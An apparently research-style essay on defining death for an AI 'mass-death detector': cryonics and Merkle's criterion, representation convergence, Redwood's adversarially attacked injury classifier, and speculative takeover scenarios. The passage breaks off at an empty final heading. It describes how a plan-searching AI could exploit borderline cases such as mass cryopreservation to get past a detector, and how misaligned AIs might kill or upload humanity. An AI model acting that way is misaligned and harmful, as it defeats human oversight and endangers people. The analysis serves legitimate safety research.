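No treatment available in 2026 could revive a stored person, so a rule that fixes the technology at this date counts all stored people as dead. Merkle, an advocate of cryonics, wanted a definition of death that later inventions could not overturn. He published it in *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992) and gives a shorter version in *Information-Theoretic Death*. By this information-theoretic criterion, a person is dead once the "structures that encode memory and personality" are "so disrupted that it is no longer possible in principle to recover them". A person is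 not dead if someone could in principle infer their memory and personality from what remains, and so restore them to a working state.

Merkle compares the brain to a computer that stops working after falling from a seventh-floor window. The data are still on its disk, and an engineer who tried hard enough could repair the computer with all the data intact. In this comparison, cremation is like burning the disk and stirring the ashes.

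Without the requirement to infer the person from the remains, nobody would ever count as dead, because a future machine with unlimited control over atoms could build an exact copy of Anna's body from any sufficient supply of carbon, water and salts. But the machine would need information about what to build. If Anna would leave the same ashes whether or not she had learned to swim as a child, nothing done to the ashes could reveal which memory to restore.

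Let M be Anna's memory and personality, and n the molecular state of her remains. By Merkle's criterion, she is dead if H(M | n), the uncertainty about M for someone who knows n exactly, is too large. Merkle does not give a threshold. People lose memories throughout life without dying, and a patient with severe dementia may lose most of them while still walking and talking. If those memories cannot be inferred from the patient's brain, a strict reading of the criterion could count the patient as dead.

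"In principle" also needs a limit. On the usual understanding of physics, the microscopic laws never destroy information, so the ashes, smoke and escaping heat of a cremation would together still determine what had burned. Merkle gives cremation as his standard example of death, so he must have in mind remains that someone could actually collect and read. This makes his definition depend partly on technology again. He acknowledges that it also depends on physical theory, since even information-theoretic death could be reversible if certain kinds of time travel proved possible.

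Applying the criterion requires knowing which features of the brain store memory and how many copies of each memory it keeps. Suppose damage flips one synapse in five at random between "strong" and "weak". If a single synapse stores a fact, someone reading it afterwards will be wrong 20% of the time. If 15 synapses store the same fact and the reader goes by the majority, the error rate falls to about 0.4%. The same damage therefore destroys much of the memory in the first case and very little in the second. Nobody knows how much redundancy real memories have.

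### What neuroscientists expect

In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked neuroscientists how the brain stores long-term memories. They received 312 responses, of which 230 were complete. Of the 312, 33 came from researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 from people listed in the programmes of a conference on computational neuroscience.

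Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than in molecular details. They agreed less about whether structure is sufficient. When asked whether one could in principle read at least one specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, including its biomolecules, 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed.

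The survey also asked about aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, in which technicians fix the brain with chemicals before vitrifying it. Respondents estimated the probability that a successfully preserved brain would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median was 41%, but few answers were close to it because most clustered around 10% and 75%. The median was 30% among the memory specialists and 50% in the conference group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

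Decoding some memories is much less than restoring a person, so the survey also covered emulations, digital brains that would reproduce the original's long-term memory behaviour. Respondents gave a median probability of 40% that someone could in theory create one from a preserved brain, and 62% if researchers had first recorded the electrical activity of the same animal's brain cells. Some respondents therefore seem to think that structure alone leaves out something useful.

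Respondents also disagreed about the level of detail that matters. Most thought that a reader could ignore the atomic make-up of biomolecules but would need cellular structures about 500 nanometres across. They reached no clear agreement on the levels in between.

These figures measure opinion, and the response rates were only 12.1% and 7.3%. One author works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the answer, although the invitation to respondents mentioned only the neuroscience of memory. The preservation questions also assumed ideal conditions, so a respondent could, without contradiction, answer 75% and expect every real patient to be lost.

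### Whether a well-preserved person is dead

Advocates of cryonics argue roughly as follows:

1. A person's memory and personality, and so their identity, depend on stored structure in the brain, not on its ongoing activity.
2. Good preservation keeps that structure.
3. If the structure survives, someone could in principle restore the person, and what can be restored is not lost.
4. So a well-preserved person is not dead.

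For the first premise, *Structural brain preservation* cites patients like Anna, whose memories survive surgery on an electrically silent brain, and people who recovered after long burial in avalanches. These cases are good evidence that memory does not need continuous electrical activity. They are weaker evidence that structure alone is enough, because the patients' molecules kept moving throughout.

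Even if structure is enough, synapses may not be the structure that matters most. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* describes experiments on neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia*. Researchers eliminated synapses that had grown during learning, yet the memory apparently persisted in the cell bodies and could be restored. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note that the tiny spines on mature hippocampal neurons disappear in the cold and return to the same places on rewarming, so something else must record where they belong. Neither finding refutes the first premise, since a cell body is also structure. But a preservation method that kept the synapses and lost this other record might lose the memory.

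An animalist would object that memory is the wrong thing to look for, because Anna is an organism, not the information in her brain. Merkle instead quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who identifies a person with "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body". This supports the view that the particular atoms do not matter, but it supports Merkle less well when a brain is vitrified, because the process has stopped even if the pattern remains.

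Real cases cast the most doubt on the second premise. In *Cryopreservation of a Human Brain and Its Experimental Correlate in Rats* (2020), workers at a funeral home in Argentina perfused the head of a 78-year-old woman with 13% dimethyl sulfoxide and 13% glycerol, less than half the total concentration that German and colleagues used for mouse brains. They then froze her brain at −80 °C. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes a brain that pathologists removed and began to fix 20 hours after death. Synapses were still visible in the small sample they examined, but holes had formed throughout the surrounding mesh of fibres.

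Images have improved with better methods but are not yet decisive. *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification* reports that vitrification can preserve the fine structure of a whole rabbit brain without chemical fixation. The same team also examined a small piece of rehydrated human tissue but, according to *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, used only a light microscope, which cannot show whether the connections between neurons are traceable.

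In *Will Cryonics Work?*, Merkle claims that there is no evidence that current procedures cause information-theoretic death. But we don't know the code for memory, so it is hard to say what such evidence would look like, and its absence should not be very reassuring. His argument that damage matters only if it hides what was there before is more convincing. For example, a crack through a vitrified brain looks terrible, but the two sides may still fit together.

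The third premise claims both that a future technology could restore a working brain from the preserved structure, which may be true, and that this brain would be Anna's rather than a replica's. Suppose a scanner records every detail of her structure and somebody then burns her body. By Merkle's reasoning, the recording might be enough to restore her, so she would not be dead, although only data remains of her. If two laboratories each built a person from the recording, both people would remember being Anna, but they could not both be her.

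A defender can avoid this by requiring that the original brain survive and that repairs keep most of it. The argument then covers fewer cases but becomes more plausible. *Defining Death* describes such a person as paused, neither living nor dead, which resembles Feldman's view of the dry tardigrade. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows that the person is not dead without showing that she is alive. A plan that stored everyone in this condition would leave nobody living in the ordinary sense.

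### Three bodies at −135 °C

Suppose three people lie in adjacent tanks at −135 °C. A team reached Anna minutes after her heart stopped and vitrified her well. Ben's body went into an ordinary freezer a day after his death, without cryoprotectant, and was later moved to his tank. Clara's doctors pumped glutaraldehyde through her blood vessels, linking the proteins in her cells into a rigid mesh, and then vitrified her.

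Chemical fixation gives the clearest images of the brain's wiring. In the test recorded in *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images*, the researcher began the perfusion in a live rabbit, so the fixative arrived before the tissue could decay. But the process kills the cells, and warming doesn't revive them. Fixation also doesn't keep every kind of information accessible indefinitely. Some molecules in fluid-stored tissue gradually become harder to detect with antibodies, which is partly why Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026) developed the protocol in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* for storing fixed brains in the cold.

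The table below shows how each criterion classifies the three bodies. The test in the middle column is stricter than Merkle's because it requires that the original cells be able to work again.

| Body | No treatment of 2026 could restart it | Its own cells could never work again | Information-theoretic criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, well vitrified | dead | possibly not dead | not dead if the surviving structure holds her memories |
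| Ben, badly frozen | dead | probably dead | unknown, dead if the damage has scrambled the wiring |
| Clara, chemically fixed | dead | dead | not dead if the surviving structure holds her memories |

The middle test puts Clara with Ben, because neither is likely to have cells that could work again. The information-theoretic criterion puts her with Anna, and she may even have the stronger claim, since researchers have found it easier to trace wiring in fixed brains. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* reports that synapses were visible in earlier vitrified tissue, but nobody could clearly follow the fibres that connect them.

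Ben's case depends on the fine detail of what ice did to his nerve fibres. If it pushed them aside without breaking them, a good enough reader might work out where they had been. If it tore them and mixed up the ends, many different brains could have left the same debris. Two bodies with the same amount of ice could differ in this way.

An organ-level world model describes all three bodies identically. A molecular model can contain the difference, but it doesn't identify which structures store memories. To calculate H(M | n), an AI would need the position of every fibre and a theory of how brains store memories. Nobody can yet check its answer by reviving Anna and asking her what she remembers.

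The AI would not need to find the answer to make accurate predictions either, because hardly anything in the tanks moves. Unless someone planned to warm a body or read its brain, the AI could predict the contents of all three tanks for centuries without learning which of them, if any, still holds a person.

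## What present AI systems have learned about alive and dead

People in storage tanks are rare, and most people an AI reads about or sees in photographs are far easier to classify as alive or dead. Researchers can examine trained systems to find out what concepts they have formed from this material, and whether systems built differently have formed the same ones. The best-known studies use everyday objects, photographs and captions, and barely cover human death.

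### Similar neighbours in different networks

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) claims that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same events, so a vision model and a language model that learn enough should end up with similar descriptions of them.

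A network turns each input into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Two networks' points are hard to compare directly, because one network may use 1,000 numbers and the other 4,000. Huh and colleagues therefore compare neighbours. Let A(i) be the k inputs whose points lie closest to input i in one network, and B(i) the k closest in the other. The alignment of the two networks is the average over all inputs of

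|A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

which is 1 if they always pick the same neighbours. To compare a vision model with a language model, the team gave photographs to the first and their captions to the second.

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. Better language models also matched vision models more closely, but the alignment between language and vision reached only 0.16. With k = 10, that score means the networks share 1.6 of every ten nearest neighbours on average, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance in a set of 1,024 photographs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

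The low score does not rule out a reliable detector of mass death. Suppose two networks receive descriptions of thousands of living patients and thousands of corpses. Anna's ten nearest neighbours in one network could all be different from her ten in the other. If all twenty are alive, a rule that takes a vote among the neighbours counts her as alive in both. A high score would not guarantee that the detector works, because the networks could share every neighbour and still group people by age and clothing rather than by whether they are alive.

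Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best of them, and training favours simple solutions. They accept that networks cannot converge if their data contain different information. A photograph of Anna asleep might look like one taken a minute after her death, although their captions would differ. In a test with captions of different lengths, more detailed captions brought the representations of language and vision models closer together.

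### Disputes over the measurements

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that a similarity score can rise even when the networks have not become more alike. Some measures give higher scores by chance when networks use more numbers to represent each input. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which raises the scores of deeper networks because they have more pairs to compare. To correct for both effects, the team repeatedly shuffled the data so that photographs no longer went with their own captions, recalculated the score each time, and counted only the part of the original score that exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones.

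They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the whole arrangement of points, but stayed near 0.85 for the measure based on neighbours. The models placed the same inputs close together, but at different distances. A detector that counts a body as dead when its representation is more than a fixed distance from those of known living bodies might therefore fail in another network. A detector that takes a vote among neighbours would have a better chance of working.

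Whether the whole arrangements are converging is still disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend, so they may be converging after all. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in more than scale, because one compares relations between points and the other distances.

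Some of the similarity may not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Similarity was 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for untrained ones with random weights, which suggests that much of the resemblance comes from their shared design. Gröger and colleagues found that network width inflates this type of measure, so the exact gap is uncertain. The 2026 paper also found that models which represent their inputs similarly can still reason differently, so two models might represent Anna's medical notes in much the same way and disagree about whether she is dead.

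*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that measures of this kind cannot establish what a representation is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If part of a network is active for every living person, it could represent "alive" or "alive or on a ventilator". Even a perfect match between two networks on this part would not show which of these they share.

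All these comparisons use networks that process images or text, but a detector of mass death needs a world model that predicts the effects of actions. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have largely left open whether such models converge.

### Animate is not the same as alive

Psychologists study how people group objects by showing them three at a time and asking which is the odd one out. Du, Fu and Wen (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave this task to AI models and collected 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects. They then looked for a short list of numbers for each object that would reproduce the models' choices, and arrived at 66 numbers, or dimensions, which people could interpret. The similarities between objects also resembled patterns of activity in several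 regions of the human brain, including those that respond to bodies and faces.

A model that consistently picks the hammer as the odd one out from a dog, a horse and a hammer may be distinguishing animate things from inanimate ones. But an oak is alive without being animate, and a dead dog is still a dog. The task compares kinds of object, so a model could make all the same choices as people without distinguishing a living dog from a dead one.

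Vision models may be least alike in how they represent the distinction a detector needs, between a living person and a dead one. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* breaks down the representations of 162 models into dimensions and measures how often each dimension recurs across models. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions predicted people's odd-one-out choices with 42% accuracy, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The shared dimensions mostly reflect differences between categories, while those specific to one model vary more within a category. A sleeping woman and a woman who has just died both belong to the category "person", so the difference between them is of the kind these models share less, although the study did not test that pair.

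Models that learn from text face another limit. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that concepts formed from text alone predict people's judgements and resemble activity in the brain. But *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares models with human ratings of about 4,442 words and finds that the models match people much less well on features tied to the senses and movement than on other features. "Dead" has both kinds of feature. A model can learn from text that the dead leave their property to heirs, but people also know death by cold skin and the absence of breath. Text describes those signs too, so the finding is a reason for caution but does not show that language models confuse the living with the dead.

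### An injury detector from 2022

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build something closer to a catastrophe detector. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the project. A language model added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and a second model, the classifier, had to reject any addition in which somebody was hurt. The team treated a missed injury as the catastrophe. They chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them easily.

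The hired labellers still needed a definition. A sentence counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced "a new injury to a living person or animal", or showed that a known injury was worse than the excerpt suggested. The harm had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted. This core definition does not define "living", which caused little trouble in most stories.

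The team first trained the classifier on ordinary story excerpts. They then added examples contractors had written to fool it, paraphrases of those examples, and further examples contractors wrote with a tool that suggested which words to change. To be cautious, they rejected any sentence the final classifier scored above 0.18%.

On 100,033 new excerpts, 2,447 of which contained an injury, the final classifier missed two injuries and rejected 24.5% of the harmless sentences. These rejections did little damage to the stories, because the language model could write another sentence. An AI that proposes ways to run a power grid may not have as many good alternatives.

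The extra training made the classifier harder to fool, but contractors using the tool still found a sentence that got past it in 26 minutes, compared with 13 for the original classifier. The training did not clearly improve performance on ordinary excerpts, since the original classifier had also missed only two injuries.

Labellers disagreed about 0.391% of the ordinary excerpts and 10.2% of those written to fool a classifier. Most ordinary excerpts contain no hint of an injury, so the lower figure understates how often labellers disagreed when an injury was possible. There were about 16 disputed excerpts for every 100 that the team finally labelled injurious. Disputes were more common in the adversarial excerpts because contractors under pressure to fool a classifier tended to write ambiguous sentences.

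Some of the hard cases concerned death. In one of the two excerpts that the final classifier missed, a character is told to remember a past life, which implies that somebody once died. In an adversarial example, a character who has died sees her father smiling at her in the afterlife, which implies that he is dead too. Stories with reincarnation and ghosts make it unclear who counts as a "living person", much as ventilators do.

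The worst failure was on an unambiguous case. After about an hour with the tool, one of the researchers wrote a sentence in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly. The sentence then goes on about camouflaged ships and disguised pilots, and the classifier let it through.

The team later concluded that its first announcement had overstated the results. It found that the classifier had barely learned from the adversarial examples. Even with the threshold raised to 50%, the classifier accepted more than 99% of a held-out set of them, most of which contained injuries. The classifier was small, with 304 million parameters, and a reader showed that the much larger GPT-3 could recognise a similar death when going through the text sentence by sentence. But the researchers had written that example to fool their own classifier. Measuring how easily GPT-3 could be fooled would have required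 attacking it with the same tool.

The models of 2026 read far better than either system, so the 2022 error rates can't be used to estimate theirs. The contractors' search is more relevant today, because an AI that looks for plans its detector will accept is doing the same thing, possibly much faster. It will find clear cases that the detector misses, if there are any.

### What a direct test could establish

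None of these researchers set out to compare how a model represents living and dead people. To do so, a researcher could write pairs of descriptions that differ only in whether the person is alive, and record the numbers inside the model as it reads each one. The researcher could then train a probe, a simple formula that predicts "alive" or "dead" from those numbers, and test it on new descriptions. The probe would probably do well on clear cases with present language models, because they are trained to predict text and almost any story continues differently once a character has died.

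Success on clear cases would leave the borderline ones open. Suppose the model represents whether a person's blood circulates, as c, and whether her brain works, as b, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. The probe calculates

s = w₁c + w₂b

and reports "alive" if s is greater than ½. In the clear cases c and b are always equal, so any two weights that add up to 1 give a perfect result, with s = 1 for the living and s = 0 for the dead. A ventilated patient without brain function has c = 1 and b = 0, so her score is w₁. The probe counts her as alive if w₁ is 0.9 and as dead if it is 0.1, and no number of clear cases can show which weight is right. A training method that prefers small weights would make both of them ½, which puts this patient exactly on the threshold.

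The researcher could add borderline cases to the training data, but someone would have to label them. A neurologist might label the ventilated patient dead while the patient's father labels her alive. The probe would then learn whichever criterion the chosen labellers use. Agreement among several models would not settle the matter either, since they may all have been trained on the same laws and textbooks.

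Asking a chatbot about such a patient would be an even weaker test. The chatbot might correctly explain that American law counts her as dead but be unable to recognise her condition in a prediction about molecules.

A detector needs that ability after an ontology shift, and present models offer little evidence about it. They learn mostly from photographs and text made by people, in which human beings appear as whole bodies with names rather than as 10²⁷ molecules. The models' similarity to one another may come from this shared material. Huh and colleagues add that AI researchers often aim for systems that reason as people do, which could also make the systems' concepts more human. Both influences could be weak in an AI that has rebuilt biology from its own experiments.

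If such an AI were a generalist, it would still face pressure to perform many tasks. Huh and colleagues do not extend their claim to specialised systems, which may find shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of reality. For example, an AI that only designs drugs could predict how molecules bind without representing whether the patient survives.

Researchers could study a small version of this shift now. They could train one model on microscope images of cells and another on molecular simulations of the same types of cell, then translate a probe for living cells from the first model to the second. Biologists can check whether a cell recovers, so they would know the correct answer in many cases. Failure on single cells would be a strong reason not to rely on a probe for living people after the same change, though success would not guarantee that such a probe would work.

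## Whether the borderline cases defeat a detector of mass death

Even a probe that recognised every clear case in every world model would classify ventilated and vitrified bodies more or less arbitrarily. One defence is that this hardly matters, because such bodies are rare and nearly all the victims of a mass killing would be clear cases like Anna.

### The counting argument

Suppose 8.2 billion people are alive, and the detector sounds an alarm if a plan kills at least 1% of them, or 82 million. Suppose also that at most one million bodies are borderline at any time. For simplicity, ignore births and the people who would have died anyway. The number of deaths according to a criterion k is then

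Lₖ = (N₀ − N₁) + (bₖ₀ − bₖ₁)

where N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of clearly living people before and after the plan, and bₖ₀ and bₖ₁ are the numbers of borderline bodies that k counts as living.

The second bracket cannot exceed one million in either direction. If the number of clearly living people falls by 500 million, the death count is between 499 and 501 million under every criterion, and the alarm sounds. If the number does not fall at all, the death count is at most one million under any criterion. The choice of criterion affects the alarm only if the fall is between 81 and 83 million.

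One million is a generous allowance for brain death. By the earlier estimate, Britain would have about 33 ventilated brain-dead bodies at any one time. Britain has just under 1% of the world's people, so the same rate worldwide would give about 4,000.

The beginning of life is harder for the argument. Roughly 130 million babies are born each year, so about 100 million pregnancies are under way at any time, which is more than the alarm level. If fetuses are borderline cases, a plan that ended every pregnancy would trigger the alarm under some criteria for "a living human" but not under others. The builders could make the count definite by including only people who were already born when the plan began, but then the detector would not protect fetuses.

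A higher alarm level would tolerate more borderline cases. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) is about events that kill all or almost all humans. If the alarm sounded only at a loss of 90% of humans, one million borderline cases would be about 0.01% of the alarm level, but a plan could kill seven billion people without triggering the alarm.

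### What changes when an AI searches for plans

An AI that chooses among plans can change the number of borderline bodies, and the detector may give it a reason to do so. The counting argument doesn't account for this, because it treats the number as set by what happens in hospitals.

Suppose an AI is planning an industrial project on land where 4 billion people live. It scores a plan that kills them at 100, one that cryopreserves them at 99, and one that builds around them at 90. The AI would choose to kill them, unless a detector ruled that plan out. Its next choice would then depend on whether the detector counts cryopreserved people as living. If the detector counts them as dead because no treatment available in 2026 could revive them, the number of living people falls from 8.2 billion to 4.2 billion and the alarm sounds. If it counts them as living because their brains still hold their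 memories, the number stays at 8.2 billion, no alarm sounds, and the AI cryopreserves all 4 billion.

For this to happen, the AI only has to discard the plans that the detector rejects and choose the best of the rest, even if it doesn't hate anyone or want to fool the detector. A penalty for each death would have the same effect.

The danger grows as the AI considers more plans. Suppose one plan in 100,000 does great harm in a way that the definition of death doesn't cover. An AI that considers ten plans has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one. An AI that considers a million will find about ten, and it will choose one of them if that plan scores better than the harmless ones.

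Any human reviewer would reject a plan to store 4 billion people, because it would be enormous and very conspicuous. But people want a detector because they expect an AI to produce plans too numerous or too complicated for them to review. The counting argument is still convincing for wars, epidemics and accidents, because their outcomes aren't selected by how a detector would classify them.

### Killing people or keeping them

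An AI might have a reason to put people into a borderline condition even without a detector. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, with a 25% chance that nobody would survive. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, so his reasoning deserves more attention than his figures.

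Greenblatt expects the AIs' industrial expansion would kill everyone, perhaps by boiling the oceans, unless the AIs had some motive to keep people alive. He thinks a very weak motive could be enough, because keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. Preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use. Sheltering people while destroying the biosphere would take less, and keeping them only as uploads (digital emulations of their scanned brains) might take about a trillionth.

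Uploading people would take the fewest resources of these options, but its status as survival is also the most open to dispute. People in a shelter or on an intact Earth are alive by every criterion. An upload has no circulation, brainstem or cells, so it is a living human only if a person is a pattern of information. An AI with a weak preference for keeping humans alive has a reason to choose the arrangement that uses the fewest resources while still fitting its own concept of a living human, so saving resources could be enough to make it favour borderline outcomes.

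In his estimate, Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person did not consent and would not be fine with it on reflection. He also counts drastic alterations, such as rewiring people's brains so that they highly approve of the AI. This is a reasonable account of what people would mind losing, but it would be hard to build into a detector. Two brain scans could be physically alike, yet only one would count as a death, because the two people would judge them differently on reflection. The detector would have to predict those judgements as well as detect what happened to the bodies.

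One reader of the notes thought there was at most a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care about people even a little. If some goal concerning humans did survive training, the reader expected it to be a degraded one that crude simulations of people praising the AI would satisfy. Those simulations would also fool a detector that used the same degraded concept of a human, as would Wentworth's easily maintained replacements for people.

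### Entombed but alive

Some terrible outcomes involve no borderline cases. TimesLIVE's *Machines will take over and destroy us* (2015) reports an example from Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher. A machine told to keep humans safe and happy might put everyone in "concrete coffins on heroin drips".

These people's hearts beat and their brains work, so all 8.2 billion are alive by every criterion. A perfect detector of mass death would stay silent, and it would be right about the number of deaths. A better definition of "alive" would not help, because the builders prohibited only death. (Armstrong also warns that a machine told to prevent human suffering might kill everyone. A death count would catch that plan easily.)

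### Four remedies

To handle borderline cases, the builders could count someone as living only if that person meets every criterion. They could also raise an alarm when a plan moves people from clearly alive to borderline without their agreement, prohibit plans that cross a person's physical boundary, or have the AI stop and ask people whenever the concept of a living human splits.

The table applies these remedies to the five hard cases. In every row except the first, a plan puts 100 million healthy people in the condition, and they are still in it when the plan ends.

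| Case | Require every criterion | Flag the change | Protect boundaries | Stop and ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New molecular model, nobody harmed | false alarm if one criterion translates badly | false alarm if the old and new models disagree | silent if it still finds whole bodies | easy question |
| Brain-dead and ventilated | alarm | alarm | alarm | disputed question |
| Awake but dependent on machines | silent | silent | alarm | probably no question |
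| Suspended animation | alarm | alarm | alarm | disputed question |
| Cryopreservation | alarm | alarm | alarm | disputed question |

### Requiring every criterion

Let rₖ(n) be 1 if criterion k counts a body in state n as living, and 0 if not. The strict rule is

alive(n) = minₖ rₖ(n)

so a body counts as living only if every criterion accepts it. If a plan cryopreserves 4 billion people, the count falls to 4.2 billion and the alarm sounds. Nobody has to settle whether stored people are really dead.

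This rule would cause few false alarms in today's hospitals. It excludes ventilated brain-dead patients, but they are far too few to trigger the alarm. It might also exclude Anna during her cold surgery, but she wakes before the plan ends.

The builders must still choose the criteria carefully. If they add "breathes unaided" as a precaution, the detector would classify a plan to save 100 million pneumonia patients with ventilators as mass death.

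An ontology shift is a greater difficulty, because every criterion has to translate correctly into the new ontology. If there are five criteria and each independently has a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all five do is only 0.95⁵, or about 77%. This risk is somewhat less worrying because a criterion that wrongly accepts everybody does little damage as long as the others still work, and one that wrongly rejects everybody makes the count useless, but people will at least notice.

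The strict rule misses harm to people who are already borderline. Suppose that by 2100, 200 million people have chosen cryopreservation, and a plan thaws and destroys them all. The strict count does not include them, so it does not fall. The builders could add a second, generous count of every body that meets at least one criterion, and sound the alarm if either count falls by 82 million. Destroying the stored people would then set off the alarm by lowering the generous count. The strict count would still fall as people entered storage.

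### Flagging imposed changes

If 100 million healthy people chose to enter storage, a strict count would fall by as much as if they had been forced. A rule that flags only imposed changes would avoid a false alarm in the voluntary case.

In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong gives a reason to treat such changes as suspect. He argues that in situations very unlike our own, closely related terms begin to mean different things, and some of our preferences may stop making sense. Being warm, breathing, aware and not dead ordinarily go together. A plan that separates them for millions of people puts humanity in a situation where our concepts give little guidance, which Armstrong would avoid by default.

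The rule should count only people who would have remained clearly alive without the plan. An unconscious patient bleeding to death cannot agree to emergency cooling, but without it she would die, so cooling her should not count against the plan. For the same reason, the rule does not count a patient whose body is kept working by a ventilator after a stroke has destroyed the brain. If the plan caused the brain damage, the rule counts the patient.

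Consent is the weakest part of this rule. People might agree to storage because they misunderstood it, especially if the AI that proposed the plan also explained it to them. Greenblatt's test of what people would accept on reflection is better in principle, but much harder to compute. A detector that ignored consent would be simpler, and persuading people to agree would not change its output. It would give a false alarm for any voluntary programme that put 82 million people into a borderline condition, but no such programme exists. Ignoring consent seems the safer choice for the next few years.

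The detector must also judge the beginning and end of a plan in the same world model, because a finer model will contain new puzzles like the carbon-14 diamond. If the detector used the organ model for the beginning and the molecular model for the end, it could report that 8.2 billion people had become borderline cases when nothing had happened to them.

The detector should also compare each person's condition with their condition at the start of the plan, not the day before. The imaginary surgeons replaced Anna's body one function at a time, and perhaps no single operation made her a borderline case, although the whole series did.

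This remedy would not protect the people in coffins, because they are clearly alive throughout.

### Protecting boundaries

A boundary rule does not have to classify anyone as alive or dead. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes Andrew Critch's definition of a boundary as an "approximate causal separation of regions" in a physical or abstract space. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and a national border.

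Critch formalises boundaries with Markov blankets. Let V be the state of a person's insides, B the state of her boundary and E the state of her surroundings. B is a Markov blanket if

P(V, E | B) = P(V | B) · P(E | B)

This is the mediation condition for natural latents, with the skin in place of the latent. In Critch's directed version, the surroundings may influence the inside only through the boundary's incoming channels, such as the eyes and ears, and the inside may influence the surroundings only through the boundary's outgoing channels, such as the muscles.

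One can measure a violation over a short step of time by the conditional mutual information

I(Vₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Bₜ)

This is the number of bits that the surroundings add about the person's next internal state, for someone who already knows her present internal state and her boundary. If the boundary holds, the number is 0. Suppose a bullet is equally likely to enter Anna's chest or to miss her. Its path adds at least 1 bit about what will be inside her a moment later. A syringe of vaccine that is equally likely to enter her arm or stay on the tray also adds at least 1 bit. The measure can detect that something crossed the boundary, but not whether it did harm.

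The formula's great advantage is that it does not mention hearts, brains or life, so one can test for conditional independence in an organ model or a molecular one. Davidad hoped that boundaries could supply a safety property that implies at least that nobody dies, "relative to alien and shifting predictive ontologies". The rule also flags mass cryopreservation without settling the status of stored people, because pumping cryoprotectants through 4 billion people crosses 4 billion boundaries. It flags the drips in Armstrong's example too, but it misses a coffin that only surrounds someone, because the coffin does not cross her skin.

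Somebody still has to specify which boundaries belong to people. Anna's body contains trillions of cell membranes, and one reader of the compilation cites a result that such separations are ubiquitous in complex systems. If that is right, a new world model will contain far too many boundaries. A brain-dead body also has a skin, so the rule would count every organ removal from a brain-dead donor as a violation. If Anna were on life support, the rule would have to specify whether her boundary includes her pump.

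Surgery is the obvious source of false alarms. The same reader objected that a surgeon acts ethically when intruding on a patient's boundaries. The compiler replied that there is no conflict if the patient has consented, but added that consent does not excuse every violation. The boundary rule needs an exception for consent, because otherwise a vaccination campaign that reached 1% of humanity would produce 82 million violations, enough to trigger the alarm. That exception raises the same difficulties over consent as the previous remedy.

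The compilation repeats davidad's point that his plan probably could not keep people from dying of cancer, because cancer takes place inside the Markov blanket and treating it would conflict with preserving that boundary. His plan could still protect them from violence and pandemics. This limit is tolerable for a detector of mass death, because ordinary cancers would occur without the AI's plan, and an AI plan that gave millions of people cancer by releasing a chemical would have to get the chemical across that boundary and into their bodies.

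The reader's other, more serious objection is that an AI could cause everyone's death without anything crossing anybody's skin. It could automate the whole economy, wait until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stop maintaining the systems that keep them alive. The compiler suggested that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. But a rule about promises is much harder to state in terms of molecules, so this answer loses the main advantage of boundaries. An ordinary death count would detect these deaths, since the victims go from clearly alive to clearly dead. The boundary rule should therefore supplement the death count rather than replace it.

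The counting argument does not help if a detector takes a minimum over people instead of a sum. Davidad has described a "night watchman" AI that does this, scoring an outcome by the citizen whose boundaries are violated most. A single doubtful case can then determine the score, whereas a million would make little difference to a sum with an alarm level of 82 million.

### Stopping to ask

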